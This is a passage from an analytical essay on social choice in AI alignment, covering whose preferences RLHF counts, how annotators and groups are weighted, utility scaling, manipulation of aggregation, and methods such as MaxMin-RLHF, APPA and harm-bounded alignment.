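Baum argues that designers can't leave these decisions to the AI. A system could ask people who should count, but it would first need a list of people to ask. American women, for example, gained the vote because men voted to give it to them. Similarly, people can't vote on which voting rule to use without already having one. This applies even to "coherent extrapolated volition", Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that a superintelligent AI should work out what humanity would want if people were as smart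 as the AI. Somebody still has to tell the AI whose wishes to extrapolate, and how.

The argument shows that designers have to choose a starting list, but not that this choice settles the outcome. If several starting lists would grow into the same final list, the choice wouldn't matter much. Baum's own example partly supports this reply, since an all-male electorate did extend the vote to women. But that took well over a century, and it happened because women could campaign, which animals and people who aren't born yet can't do.

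How preferences are measured can matter as much as whose preferences are counted. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A self-driving car that copies her driving will go fast, while one that follows her stated views on how cars should be driven will save energy. Baum also cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount future gains and losses, which found rates from −6% to infinity. At −6% a year, $100 next year is worth about $106 today, and at an infinite rate it is worth nothing. Much of the variation seems to come from the researchers' methods.

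### Standing

RLHF usually counts the preferences of annotators rather than those of users. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) compares annotators with voters. In a textbook election, a fixed set of voters ranks all the candidates, but in RLHF each annotator sees only a few answers, each answer reaches only a few annotators, and nothing guarantees which annotators judge which answers. Advice for people with a rare disease may never reach an annotator who has it. On the other hand, developers can pay annotators to compare answers carefully, which users rarely have time to do.

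AI systems also affect people who never use them. Baum again uses the example of a self-driving car, whose energy use per mile varied by 13% in one study, depending on its programming. Suppose that driving faster raises the one occupant's utility by 5 but lowers the utility of 100 other people by 0.1 each through pollution. Total utility over all 101 people then falls by 5, but a car that learns only from its occupants will still speed up. Counting the preferences of everyone affected also creates a problem, because many people have preferences about conversations that are none of their business, such as a stranger's questions about contraception. For non-users, designers could count only harms, but they would then have to decide what a harm is.

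Baum also considers people whom designers might want to exclude. Counting murderers could make a system more dangerous, but excluding "antisocial" people requires defining who they are, and past definitions of madness look badly wrong today. Children under 15 are about a quarter of humanity. Parents may speak for them well enough, although younger people often hold different views from their elders, for instance about gay and transgender people.

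Future people could vastly outnumber us, since the Earth should remain habitable for a few billion years, but most people discount what happens to them. A system that counts only the present generation could therefore use up resources that later generations need. Designers can't survey people who don't exist, so someone alive today has to guess what they would want. The number of future people also depends on the choices being made, which brings back the disagreement between total and average aggregation.

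Animals can suffer, which is a strong reason to count them. Baum warns that if robots run factory farms and learn their values only from the managers, they could treat animals even worse than human workers do. The main difficulty is measurement, because we can watch a cow's behaviour or scan its brain, but we don't know what it is like to be a cow. Designers could count animals indirectly, through the people who care about them, as Hibbard's design does for people born later, but then an animal that nobody cares about would have no weight.

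Baum cites some authors who would give standing to AI systems that are self-conscious and can pursue the good of a group, and another who says we shouldn't build systems that would deserve it. Copying makes the question harder, because ten people can outvote one AI system but not eleven copies of it. If every copy has a vote, whoever controls the most computers controls the result. Denying all of them a vote may exclude beings as sophisticated as the designers. The copies could share a single vote, but copies with different experiences might come to disagree.

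### Labels, people and groups

Once designers have chosen whose preferences to include, they have to decide how much each person counts. Suppose one annotator compares answers A and B 90 times and prefers A every time, while ten other annotators make one comparison each and prefer B. A gets 90% of the labels but is preferred by only 9% of the people. Training on the pooled labels puts A's score 2.2 points above B's, while counting every person equally puts B ahead by 2.3.

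Several well-known datasets were nearly this uneven. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), roughly 20 crowdworkers supplied about 80% of the data for an early Anthropic chatbot, and training gave every comparison equal weight. Five of the 56 contractors supplied about half of the data for *WebGPT* (2021), which answers questions by searching the web. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (2023) cites both figures and objects to so few people having so much power over how models behave.

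The more recent dataset in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) spreads conversations much more evenly across annotators. Its 3,603 annotators in five countries completed a median of 26 conversations, and nobody completed more than 249. Since at least half of the annotators completed 26 or more, the most prolific one supplied at most about 0.5% of the conversations.

Unequal contributions matter only if prolific annotators differ from the rest. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), about 50 of some 300 workers wrote about 80% of the attacks on a chatbot, but controlling for this didn't significantly change the main results. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) averaged one of its measures both by comparison and by annotator, and the results differed by less than a point in every category. Unequal contributions did matter for Microsoft's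 chatbot Tay, which learned from Twitter users in 2016. A small group who kept talking to it taught it obscenities. Baum suggests that giving each person an equal say might have worked better.

To give each person equal weight, developers can divide the loss from each person's comparisons by the number that person supplied:

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{\sum_i w_i}\sum_i w_i\,\frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{comparisons by } i}\ell_j .$$

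Here $N_i$ is the number of comparisons from person $i$, $\ell_j$ is the loss on comparison $j$, and $w_i$ is any further weight on the person. If every $w_i$ is equal, each of the ten single labels for B counts 90 times as much as any one label for A. If all labels are equally noisy, this unequal weighting makes the average of these 100 labels about as noisy as a plain average of 12.

*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) combines this formula with sortition, the kind of lottery that selects members of citizens' assemblies. The data contain 57,750 comparisons from 1,394 people. The lottery draws panels of 145 people that roughly match the US population on seven characteristics, such as age, religion and education. It makes the smallest chance of selection as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on, which is leximin applied to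 people's chances instead of their utilities.

Sana and colleagues trained one model on a single panel drawn by lottery and another on everyone, weighting person $i$ by their chance of selection, $w_i$. GPT-5.2 then ranked the models' answers by how well they followed 75 principles that about 1,000 US adults had drawn up in an earlier project. The panel model beat a model with unweighted training 61.8% of the time, and the weighted model beat it 52.0% of the time. Both methods changed the demographic mix as well as the weight per person, so the experiment doesn't show how much equal weight contributed. The gap between 61.8% and 52.0% is also surprising, because Sana and colleagues prove that the weighted loss is the average of the losses for all the panels the lottery could draw. The panel they drew may have happened to produce a better model than most panels would.

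Developers can use weights like these only if they know who supplied each label. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that few datasets keep this information, and that HelpSteer2, for example, provides averaged scores without annotator identities. Giving people equal weight across a whole dataset also doesn't give them an equal say on each question. In the data Sana and colleagues used, only one person judged each conversation.

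*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) proposes weighting annotators by their estimated reliability. In one dataset, the annotators with the lowest estimates were mostly people who had labelled too few examples for a stable estimate. Weighting by reliability would reduce the weight of each of their labels, whereas dividing by $N_i$ would increase it.

The same problem comes up when a company measures satisfaction. Suppose it has to choose a brief or a detailed style for everyone:

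| Group | Users | Queries per user | Preferred style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers | 10 | 90 | Brief |
| Students | 80 | 1 | Detailed |
| Retired people | 10 | 2 | Brief |

The brief style is preferred in 92% of queries, by 20% of users and by two of the three groups. If the company splits the students into undergraduates and graduates, two groups prefer each style, although nobody has changed their mind. Baum compares this to gerrymandering, in which politicians redraw voting districts to win more of them.

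Weighting by query has a utilitarian defence. If the brief style makes each of a programmer's 90 queries better by 0.1, each programmer gains 9, and the ten programmers gain 90. If each of the 80 students loses 1, the students lose 80. The total over users then favours the brief style, even though most users dislike it, because heavy users have more at stake. This defence doesn't work for annotators, because the number of labels someone supplies depends on how much paid work they did, not on how much the answers affect them.

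### Proportional shares

Weights decide which side wins, but the losing side may get nothing. If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer another, both Nash learning and RLHF without a penalty for drift produce the first answer every time. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) want a model to produce each answer roughly in proportion to the share of people who rank it first, as they describe in *Population-Proportional Preference Learning from Human Feedback*.

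Pairwise comparisons don't fully reveal people's first choices. Suppose one annotator ranks three answers A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A. Every pair is tied. Every pair is also tied if the rankings are B, A, C and C, A, B, but now B has half the first choices instead of none.

The data do set an upper limit. Everyone whose favourite is $y$ prefers $y$ to each rival, so the share of people who rank $y$ first can't be larger than

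$$u(y)=\min_{z\neq y}P(y\succ z).$$

Kim and colleagues produce each answer with a probability proportional to this limit. In the earlier election with 23 voters, A's worst result is 8 votes against C, B's is 11 against A, and C's is 10 against B:

| Answer | Share of first choices | Upper limit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 34.8% | 34.8% | 27.6% |
| B | 39.1% | 47.8% | 37.9% |
| C | 26.1% | 43.5% | 34.5% |

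C gets more than its share because many people rank it second. Still, each answer gets at least 79% of its share. Developers can calculate this guarantee from the comparisons alone by dividing 1 by the sum of the limits.

Proportional shares can lead to choices that people like less on average. Kim and colleagues tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. People preferred the film chosen by standard RLHF to a random one 78% of the time, against 60% for the most proportional version of the new method. In that version, the answer that fell furthest short of its proportional share got 49% of it on average, while under RLHF some favourites got nothing. A parameter lets developers choose points in between. The gain in proportionality almost disappeared in a test on a small language model, where another model replaced the human annotators. The new method was slightly more proportional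 than DPO in two categories and less proportional in the third.

The shares also don't reflect how much people care. In the earlier case, where 70% gain 1 and 30% lose 10, if everyone votes for the answer that suits them, the model produces the new answer 70% of the time and average utility falls by 1.61. Always producing the new answer would be worse, with a fall of 2.3, but keeping the old answer would avoid any loss. The "population" here is also only the population in the data, so with pooled labels, the annotator with 90 labels would get answer A 90% of the time.

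### Guarantees for overlapping groups

A chatbot that has information about its users can give different people different answers. If half of users get a utility of 1 from answer A and 0 from answer B, and the other half get the reverse, any fixed mix of the two answers gives an average utility of 0.5. Giving each user their favourite raises the average to 1.

Developers could train a separate model for each group if every user belonged to only one. But a user may be over 65, a parent and a coffee expert, and the models for those groups may give different outputs. Training a model for every combination of $K$ groups could take $2^K$ models, many with almost no data.

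Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) offer a solution in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*. Their algorithm keeps a separate mix of answers for each group and serves each user a weighted blend of the mixes for that user's groups. Whenever a user compares two answers, the algorithm shifts the mixes of all that user's groups towards the answer the user preferred. It also gives more weight to groups whose own mix would have done better than the blend. The finished model averages the blends from every round of training.

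With enough data, no fixed mix of answers can beat the model by more than a small margin in any named group's comparisons. If choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, average utility in each group is then within the factor that Gölz and colleagues proved to be the best possible for a whole population. That factor, about 2.34 in the earlier example, falls to nearly 1 for a group whose members almost all share a favourite. Developers need 50 times as many users in total to get the same accuracy for a group with 1% of users as for one with 50%.

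Brodkey and colleagues tested this on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, with six overlapping groups. For each group, they divided the best average utility that any fixed mix of coffees could give it by the average utility it actually got. For the worst-off group by this measure, the ratio averaged 1.08 with their method and 1.28 with Nash learning, which learns a single mix for everyone. Serving the four coffees at random gave 1.12, so Nash learning was worse for that group than random serving. The simulated choices followed people's ratings exactly, and the theory gives no guarantee in that case, so the result is encouraging evidence that the method can work where the proof doesn't apply.

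Somebody still has to choose the groups, and the choice of coffee groups was partly a matter of judgment. Within each group the guarantee covers only the average, so members with unusual tastes can still do badly. It also gives no priority to badly off groups, since a group that gets 0.09 out of a possible 0.10 has the same ratio as one that gets 0.9 out of a possible 1. The method can't help when everyone has to live with the same result, as with pollution from cars.

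### Putting people on the same scale

Adding up people's utilities requires a common unit. Developers often get one by rescaling each person's utilities so that the worst answer is at 0 and the best at 1, or so that everyone's have the same standard deviation. Both methods assume that the quantity they equalize, the range or the standard deviation, is equally important for everyone.

The 70/30 case shows what this does to people with extreme preferences. The table gives the average change in utility from switching to the new answer, first when the scale uses only the old and new answers, and then when it also includes a third answer that leaves everyone 10 worse off than the old one:

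| Scale | Two answers | Three answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original units | −2.3 | −2.3 |
| Everyone's range is 0 to 1 | +0.4 | −0.24 |
| Everyone's standard deviation is 1 | +0.8 | −0.50 |

With only two answers, everybody's gain or loss becomes the same size, so adding up utilities amounts to a majority vote and the new answer wins. Including the third answer, which nobody is considering, reverses the result because it stretches the majority's range from 1 to 11 and shrinks their gain to 1/11.

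If the 30% would lose 100 instead of 10, the average change drops to −29.3 in the original units. On the 0-to-1 scale it stays at −0.24, and with equal standard deviations it only moves to −0.53. The 30% also lose influence over other choices. Their preference for the old answer over the third one shrinks from 1 to 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale, because the scale now has to cover their larger loss from the new answer.

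Rescaling keeps people from gaining influence by exaggerating their preferences. Baum points out that some people hold values they refuse to trade off. If one person thinks heavy pollution must never be allowed and another thinks nobody may ever restrict their driving, a system could end up with two infinitely strong preferences that conflict. Capping the strength of everyone's preferences avoids the deadlock, but it misdescribes what both people believe.

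Asking people for ratings doesn't remove the problem. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) found that the share of ratings at either end of a five-point scale ranged from 10% for one annotator to 81% for another. Someone who uses 1 and 5 where another person would use 3 and 4 has four times the influence on an average. Rescaling the ratings corrects this if the two people feel equally strongly and only use the scale differently, but it introduces an error if one of them cares more.

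A third approach, used in the Bradley-Terry model, measures utility in units of the randomness in people's choices. Suppose two people have the same amount at stake, but a careful reader picks the better answer 98% of the time and a hurried one 73%. The model then puts the utility gap between the answers at about 4 for the careful reader and 1 for the hurried one. Brodkey and colleagues, like Gölz and colleagues, assume that everyone's choices are equally noisy for a given difference in utility, which is itself an interpersonal comparison.

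Choice noise has no built-in cap, but in practice it can't measure extreme preferences. Someone with a gap of 5 between two answers picks the worse one less than 1% of the time. The median annotator in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* made 67 comparisons. Even if all 67 were between the same two answers, this person would have a 64% chance of never picking the worse one, and their record would then look the same as that of someone with a gap of 50.

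### Manipulating the result

People who know how a system counts preferences can try to change the result. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, distinguishes manipulating a system's design from manipulating the people it measures.

Misreporting preferences is the best-known kind of manipulation. In the election with 23 voters, C beat B by 25 points to 24 under the Borda rule. If two of the nine voters who rank B first and C second move C to last place, C drops to 23 points and A rises to 22, so B wins. Annotators could do the same to a reward model that ranks answers by the Borda rule. Under Kim and colleagues' method, the same lie would lower B's probability from 37.9% to 35.5%, because it raises A's upper limit. They prove that under it, a group with a share $w$ of the population can't push its favourite above a probability of $(1+w)/2$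 by misreporting.

Giving each person equal weight creates another opportunity for manipulation. If the annotator with 90 labels registers under 90 names, A's share of "people" rises from 9% to 90%. To prevent this, developers have to check identities, which is hard to do when data is collected anonymously. Copying an AI system that has voting rights would inflate its share in the same way.

Designers have more power than anyone they survey. They can give standing only to their allies, ask loaded questions or draw group boundaries that suit them. Baum thinks subtler manipulation is also possible, because many designs are ethically defensible. A company could work out the result under each design, choose the design whose result it likes best and give respectable reasons for it. Outsiders might find nothing wrong with the design.

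At the extreme, someone could change who is alive to be counted. In Baum's example, one country builds a powerful AI that follows the values of all living humans, and a rival country responds by killing everyone in the first. The AI then follows the attackers' values. Under a rule that counts whoever is currently alive, this is no different from any other change in the population. Baum argues that genocide against Indigenous peoples, who tend to place more value on nature and future generations, has already had this effect, making those values rarer in any survey taken today.

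Not all attempts to change the result are bad. Campaigners for women's suffrage changed who had standing, and moral education changes what people value. Baum concludes that designers need an ethical standard to tell good manipulation from bad, and that they can't get it from society's aggregate values, which manipulation may already have changed. One partial safeguard, used in Hibbard's design, is to fix the list of people before anyone has a reason to interfere, so that killing people doesn't remove their preferences from the count. But a fixed list also preserves its original exclusions; for example, a list of American voters from 1900 would leave out most women.

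## Training methods that state their rule

Some training methods keep people's preferences separate until a formula combines them, so researchers can replace the formula and measure what changes. The choice of formula made a large difference in some experiments and almost none in others.

### Consensus statements

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, worked with small groups of people in the UK. Each person wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower speed limits. A language model used these opinions to draft 16 statements that the group might accept. A reward model predicted how strongly each person would agree with each draft, based on that person's opinion, and a social welfare function picked the draft to show the group. The function was the power mean described earlier, set to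 average, Nash or maximin aggregation. Because the function only chooses among finished drafts, the researchers could switch aggregation rules without retraining the language model.

In an experiment, people rated statements chosen under each of the three rules. Statements chosen for average agreement did not have the highest average rating, and statements chosen for minimum agreement did not have the highest minimum. The only statistically significant difference was the opposite of what the rules should produce, with statements chosen for average agreement having higher minimum agreement than statements chosen for minimum agreement.

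Bakker and colleagues suggest that maximising the average already raised agreement among the strongest dissenters, so the rules had nearly the same effect. One of their examples shows how this can happen. Four people rated statements about smoking, written by three versions of the system, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree):

| Statement | Ratings | Average | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
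| Ban smoking in public places but not at home | 5, 7, 3, 7 | 5.5 | 735 | 3 |
| Ban smoking at home if children are present | 4, 6, 2, 4 | 4 | 192 | 2 |
| Ban smoking at home | 2, 3, 6, 3 | 3.5 | 108 | 2 |

All three rules pick the first statement. They can only give different results if one draft pleases most of the group while leaving someone worse off and another draft avoids this. In the main evaluation, everyone in the group started on the same side of the question about half the time.

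The training data may be another reason. The reward model learned from pairs of ratings by the same person. These pairs show which statement that person preferred, but not whether one person agreed more strongly than another. Choosing by the minimum requires that comparison, and Bakker and colleagues assume "for simplicity" that the scores are comparable between people.

In this system, the choice of welfare function had no measurable effect, but leaving out people's opinions did. When the researchers silently omitted some participants' opinions from the model's input, those participants agreed with the resulting statements about half a point less than the people whose opinions were included.

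Even a perfect prediction of the minimum would only identify the person who agrees least. On a question about taxing the rich, that could be the richest person in the group.

### Maximising the lowest group reward

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, apply maximin to groups of annotators during training. In the notation used earlier for RLHF, their objective is

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{u}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big]-\frac1\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}\big),$$

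where $r_u$ is a reward model for group $u$. The method needs to know which comparisons came from the same annotator, but it doesn't need group labels. It starts with a chosen number of reward models, assigns each annotator to the one that best predicts their choices, refits each reward model to its own annotators, and repeats. Training then finds the group with the lowest average reward, adjusts the chatbot to raise that reward, and checks again which group is lowest.

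In the larger of the two experiments, GPT-4 simulated two groups of annotators, with instructions that gave the groups conflicting preferences. When the groups were equal in size, a single reward model correctly predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When the first group was ten times as large as the second, the figures were 72% and 42%, so the model did worse than guessing for the smaller group.

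The researchers then trained chatbots for three such pairs of groups and measured how often each group preferred the result to the original model:

| Training | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 57.5%, 60.0% | 54.5%, 56.0% | 57.8%, 55.6% |
| Single reward model, equal groups | 56.0%, 52.0% | 53.7%, 54.0% | 55.9%, 52.6% |
| Single reward model, ten to one | 55.1%, 45.1% | 54.0%, 46.0% | 56.0%, 45.0% |

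Compared with the last row, maximin raises the smaller group's win rate by 10 to 15 points without lowering the larger group's. But the middle row is the fairer comparison, because the two group reward models came from an even mix of users, and against that row the smaller group gains only 2 to 8 points. With 50 test prompts, chance alone can easily move a win rate by about seven points.

Both groups also do better under maximin in every pair. This suggests that some of the benefit comes from using two accurate reward models instead of one inaccurate one, regardless of the rule that combines them. The baselines all use a single reward model, so the experiment doesn't show how well averaging the same two reward models would have worked.

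Chakraborty and colleagues also prove that the smaller a group is and the more distinctive its preferences are, the further a single reward model must fall short of that group's ideal. This result doesn't favour maximin in particular, since any single chatbot that serves people with conflicting preferences will fall short of somebody's ideal. *MPO* (2025), which proposes a way to combine preferences with less computation, points to two practical drawbacks of maximin: unstable training and the computation needed to fit several reward models.

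### Which group is lowest

Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, separate learning people's preferences from choosing a rule. Each comparison comes with a label for the party that made it. Their method learns a reward function for each party, and the developer then chooses average, Nash or maximin aggregation. (For preferences that form cycles, they use an unbeatable mix of answers, as in Nash learning.)

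They illustrate the method with two equally large parties and three answers:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Party 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Product | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Every pair of answers ties in the pooled comparisons, so a single reward model can't identify B as the compromise. With separate rewards, Nash welfare and maximin both select B. Averaging them still produces a tie, so the party labels help here only if the developer also chooses a rule that depends on how rewards are distributed.

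The example assumes that each party's least favourite answer is worth 0. If we add 1 to all of Party 1's rewards, the Bradley-Terry model predicts the same choices as before. But the minimum is now 0 for A, 0.5 for B and 1 for C, and the products are 0, 0.75 and 1, so both rules switch from the compromise, B, to Party 2's favourite, C.

MaxMin-RLHF fits a separate reward model to each group and then compares the models' reward levels. This is a serious problem because preference comparisons leave each model's additive constant undetermined, and the published algorithm has no step for setting it. Which group the method treats as lowest could therefore be an accident of fitting.

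Zhong and colleagues want guarantees that hold with limited data, so they judge each policy by cautious, low estimates of the parties' rewards. Suppose Party 1's estimated reward is 0.6, give or take 0.3, and Party 2's is 0.5, give or take 0.1. The low estimates are 0.3 and 0.4, so maximin helps Party 1, even though Party 1 has the higher estimated reward. This may be a sensible precaution, but it gives priority to the party with the least data, which may not be the worst off.

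### Averages, minimums and adaptive weights

*APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) compares three rules on survey questions. One dataset contains 2,554 questions from Pew's global surveys, with countries as the groups. The other uses American surveys, with groups defined by characteristics such as income, religion and party. For each question, a small language model gives one response for all the groups, either estimating how popular each option is or ranking the options. Each group's reward, between 0 and 1, measures how closely that response matches a second model's prediction of the group's own answers. The groups return only these rewards, so they can keep their survey data private.

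The rules combine the groups' rewards for each response. One takes the average and another takes the minimum. The third, APPA, gives group $g$ the weight

$$\alpha_g=\frac{e^{(1-h_g)/0.1}}{\sum_{k}e^{(1-h_k)/0.1}},$$

where $h_g$ is a running average of the group's past rewards. A group whose average is 0.1 lower than another's gets about 2.7 times as much weight. When the rewards are almost equal across groups, APPA switches to a plain average.

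The adaptive rule is roughly prioritarian, although Srewa and colleagues don't describe it this way. Its weights are proportional to the slope of the concave curve $\phi(h)=-e^{-10h}$, so training with them is close to maximising the sum of $\phi$ over the groups' average rewards.

Here are the results for ranking the options in the global surveys, with the average score across countries first and the lowest country's score second:

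| Language model | Before this training | Average rule | Minimum rule | Adaptive rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.339, 0.329 | 0.469, 0.359 | 0.475, 0.420 | 0.511, 0.461 |
| Llama | 0.461, 0.450 | 0.526, 0.417 | 0.451, 0.431 | 0.536, 0.487 |
| Qwen | 0.360, 0.351 | 0.416, 0.353 | 0.422, 0.409 | 0.442, 0.429 |

With Gemma, the lowest-scoring country scores 28% higher under the adaptive rule than under the average rule. With Llama, the average rule raises the average score but leaves the lowest-scoring country worse off than before training.

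The minimum rule never gives the highest minimum in this table, and with Llama it lowers the minimum from 0.450 to 0.431. Srewa and colleagues point out that the rule discards information by ignoring every group except the lowest. The measure of success may also contribute, because the rule takes the minimum for each response, while the table reports the lowest of the countries' averages over all questions. Suppose one model scores 0.9 and 0.5 with one country on two questions, and 0.5 and 0.9 with another country. Both countries average 0.7. The minimum rule would prefer a model that scores 0.6 with both countries on both questions, because its lowest score on each question is 0.6 instead of 0.5, even though the lowest country average falls from 0.7 to 0.6.

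The adaptive rule didn't always give the highest minimum. When the models ranked options in the American surveys, the minimum rule did so for Llama (0.294 against 0.285) and Qwen (0.237 against 0.230), although the adaptive rule had higher averages. The published tables give no margins of error, so such small differences may not mean much.

### Worst off or worst served

Srewa and colleagues plot Gemma's scores for eight of the American groups, including men, Republicans, people who didn't finish high school and people with incomes above $100,000. Under the adaptive rule, men had the lowest score of the eight, meaning Gemma's responses matched their predicted survey answers least closely. The score doesn't measure whether men have worse lives than the other groups. If Gemma had matched people with incomes above $100,000 least closely, the rule would have shifted weight to them.

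MaxMin-RLHF has the same limitation even if somebody fixes the constants, because rewards measure what people get from a chatbot and welfare measures how well their lives go. Suppose a chatbot gives tax advice to two equally large groups:

| | Welfare without the chatbot | Benefit from version 1 | Benefit from version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealthy users | 80 | 2 | 3 |
| Poor users | 20 | 5 | 3.5 |

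Maximin selects version 2 when applied to the benefits, since the lowest benefit rises from 2 to 3. It selects version 1 when applied to welfare, because poor users are then left at 25 instead of 23.5. Every prioritarian sum of welfare also favours version 1, because under version 2 the poor users lose more than the wealthy ones gain.

A developer could defend version 2 by arguing that a service should work about equally well for everyone who uses it. That view is reasonable, and public agencies might have special reasons to adopt it. But it needs a separate argument, because Parfit's argument for priority is about people who are badly off.

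The choice of groups can also change the result. Suppose ten people use a chatbot that could answer in either of two styles:

| Users | Style P | Style Q |
|---|---|---|
| Five who like short answers | 6 | 4.5 |
| Four who like long answers | 6 | 4.5 |
| One who is still learning the language | 0 | 4.5 |

If the clustering step produces two groups, it might put the language learner with the people who like long answers. That group then averages 4.8 under P, and maximin selects P. With three groups, the learner's score of 0 is the minimum, and maximin selects Q.

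Maximin over groups is equivalent to maximising the average when everyone is in one group, and to maximin over individuals when each person is a separate group. The number of groups therefore controls how much priority the rule gives to badly served individuals, even though the formula still maximises the minimum. In their larger experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues used two groups, which matched how they had built the data. Data from real annotators has no built-in number of groups. Zhong and colleagues take the parties and their weights as given.

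### A floor for each person

In August 2026 Wojtowicz and colleagues proposed a rule that protects individuals without groups. They measure each person's welfare $U_n$ as the improvement over a model that chooses between two answers at random. Their harm-bounded alignment then solves

$$\max\ \sum_n w_nU_n\quad\text{subject to}\quad U_n\ge b_n\ \text{for every person } n,$$

where $w_n$ is the person's ordinary weight and $b_n$ is a floor. They prove that the solution also maximises

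$$\sum_n (w_n+\eta_n)\,U_n,$$

where the extra weight $\eta_n$ is zero for everyone above their floor. Developers can therefore think of the floors as extra weight for the people who would otherwise fall below them.

In an extension of the 70/30 case, a chatbot gets two kinds of question equally often. On the first kind, a new answer is better than the old one by 1 for 70% of people and worse by 10 for the other 30%. On the second kind, everyone agrees that one answer is better by 0.5. The average is highest if the chatbot always gives the old answer to the first kind and the agreed answer to the second. Compared with what they would get if the chatbot chose at random, the 70% lose 0.5 on the first kind and gain 0.25 on the second, an average loss of 0.125 per question.

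With a floor of zero for everyone, the chatbot has to give the new answer 25% of the time:

| Rule | Each of the 70% | Each of the 30% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | −0.125 | 2.625 | 0.70 |
| Highest average with a floor of zero | 0 | 1.375 | 0.41 |

The combined weight of the 70% rises from 0.7 to 3. Their gain from the new answer, $3\times1$, then equals the others' loss, $0.3\times10$, so the solution can mix the two answers.

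In this example the floor protects the people with the least at stake. It saves each of the 70% an eighth of a point and costs each of the 30% ten times as much. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe a softer constraint, called public spirit, under which people accept a personal loss if

$$(1-\gamma)\times\text{personal loss}\le\gamma\times\text{gain in average welfare}.$$

Here the loss is 0.125 and the gain is 0.70, so the result with the highest average is acceptable if $\gamma$ is at least about 0.15.

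A floor of zero has the advantage over maximin that it needs no interpersonal comparison, because multiplying a person's utilities by ten, or adding a constant to them, never changes whether that person does better than they would with random answers. Maximising the average still requires such comparisons. Developers can also cap each person's loss at some fraction of the most they could have gained, which again needs no comparison between people. If they set everyone's floor at the highest level that all can reach together, the rule becomes maximin with the average as a tie-breaker, and setting the floor requires comparisons again.

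Wojtowicz and colleagues tested several welfare floors on the data from 2,387 chatbot annotators that they had used to study pooled RLHF. They estimated each person's preferences over 15 features of the answers and calculated everyone's welfare under each rule. With harm-bounded alignment, nobody fell below the chosen floor. As the floor rose towards zero, more people ended up exactly at it and mean welfare fell.

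The researchers chart this reduction in the mean without giving a number, but another of their results limits it for one version. Following a randomly drawn annotator gave a mean 26.0% below the best achievable. If each person's floor is their own welfare under that lottery, the lottery satisfies all the floors. The best model that satisfies them can't have a lower mean than the lottery, so its mean is at most 26.0% below the best achievable.

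Most of the loss in average welfare came from a few people whose floors restricted what the model could do. Removing one of them from the data let the model move back towards the highest average and benefited everyone else. A developer with a target for average welfare would therefore have a reason to leave such people out, just as the company in the earlier example scored better when dissatisfied users left.

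The protection also depends on how accurate the estimates are. In the researchers' tests, preferences fitted in this way predicted about three-quarters of the held-out choices. Someone with unusual tastes that the 15 features miss could be below the floor even though the estimate puts them above it. And because the floor concerns gains from the model, it protects a rich person who gets bad answers but not a poor person whose answers are slightly better than random.

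### Asking users more questions

A chatbot can also reduce inequality by finding out more about each user. In the sushi experiment described earlier, greater inequality aversion, $\gamma$, meant asking more questions. But Park and colleagues prove that in their theoretical model the best number of questions can rise with $\gamma$ and then fall again. A small version of the model shows why the direction varies. Suppose users have three yes-or-no preferences. Half of them start with "yes" to everything and half with "no" to everything, and each preference then has a 10% chance of flipping. A user's utility starts at 3 and falls by 1 for each wrong guess, and by a fixed cost for each question:

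| Cost of a question | Best number for the average | Best number under extreme inequality aversion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Asking one question gives the best average in both cases, because the answer usually reveals which half the user belongs to. If questions are only a small burden, asking all three leaves everybody at 2.1, and nobody suffers from a wrong guess. If a question is as bad for the user as a wrong guess, asking all three leaves everybody at 0. With fewer questions, only users for whom every guess is wrong end up at 0. These are at least 9% of users if the system asks one question, but as few as 4.5% if it asks none and guesses a mixture of "yes" and "no". In this second case, extreme inequality aversion in Park and colleagues' model favours asking nothing, because that leaves the fewest people at 0.

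In the sushi experiment, more aversion led to more questions because the penalty was 0.3 per question. A developer using $\gamma$ therefore has to estimate how much users dislike answering questions, and this estimate can matter as much as $\gamma$.

The worst-off user in Park and colleagues' model is whoever faces the most questions and wrong guesses, so this too measures how badly people are served. The model counts each question as the same burden for everyone, but Park and colleagues acknowledge that the burden varies with people's circumstances. Someone who reads slowly, or who is using the chatbot during a short break at work, may find ten questions much harder to get through than someone with a free afternoon. A system that asks everyone more questions to help people with rare tastes could then make things worse for people who are short of time, some of whom may have been worse off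 to begin with.

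## Does the hidden-assumptions charge apply to these designs?

Researchers who train on separate reward functions usually say how they combine them, while developers who pool everyone's comparisons usually don't. The hidden-assumptions charge therefore can't apply equally to every design. As an argument, it has four premises:

1. Training a single objective on many people's preferences fixes an aggregation rule.
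2. The makers do not state that rule.
3. Other defensible rules would make the system behave differently.
4. The unstated rule belongs to population ethics.

If only the last premise fails, the design still has a hidden ethical assumption, but one about fairness or voting rather than about how many people there should be.
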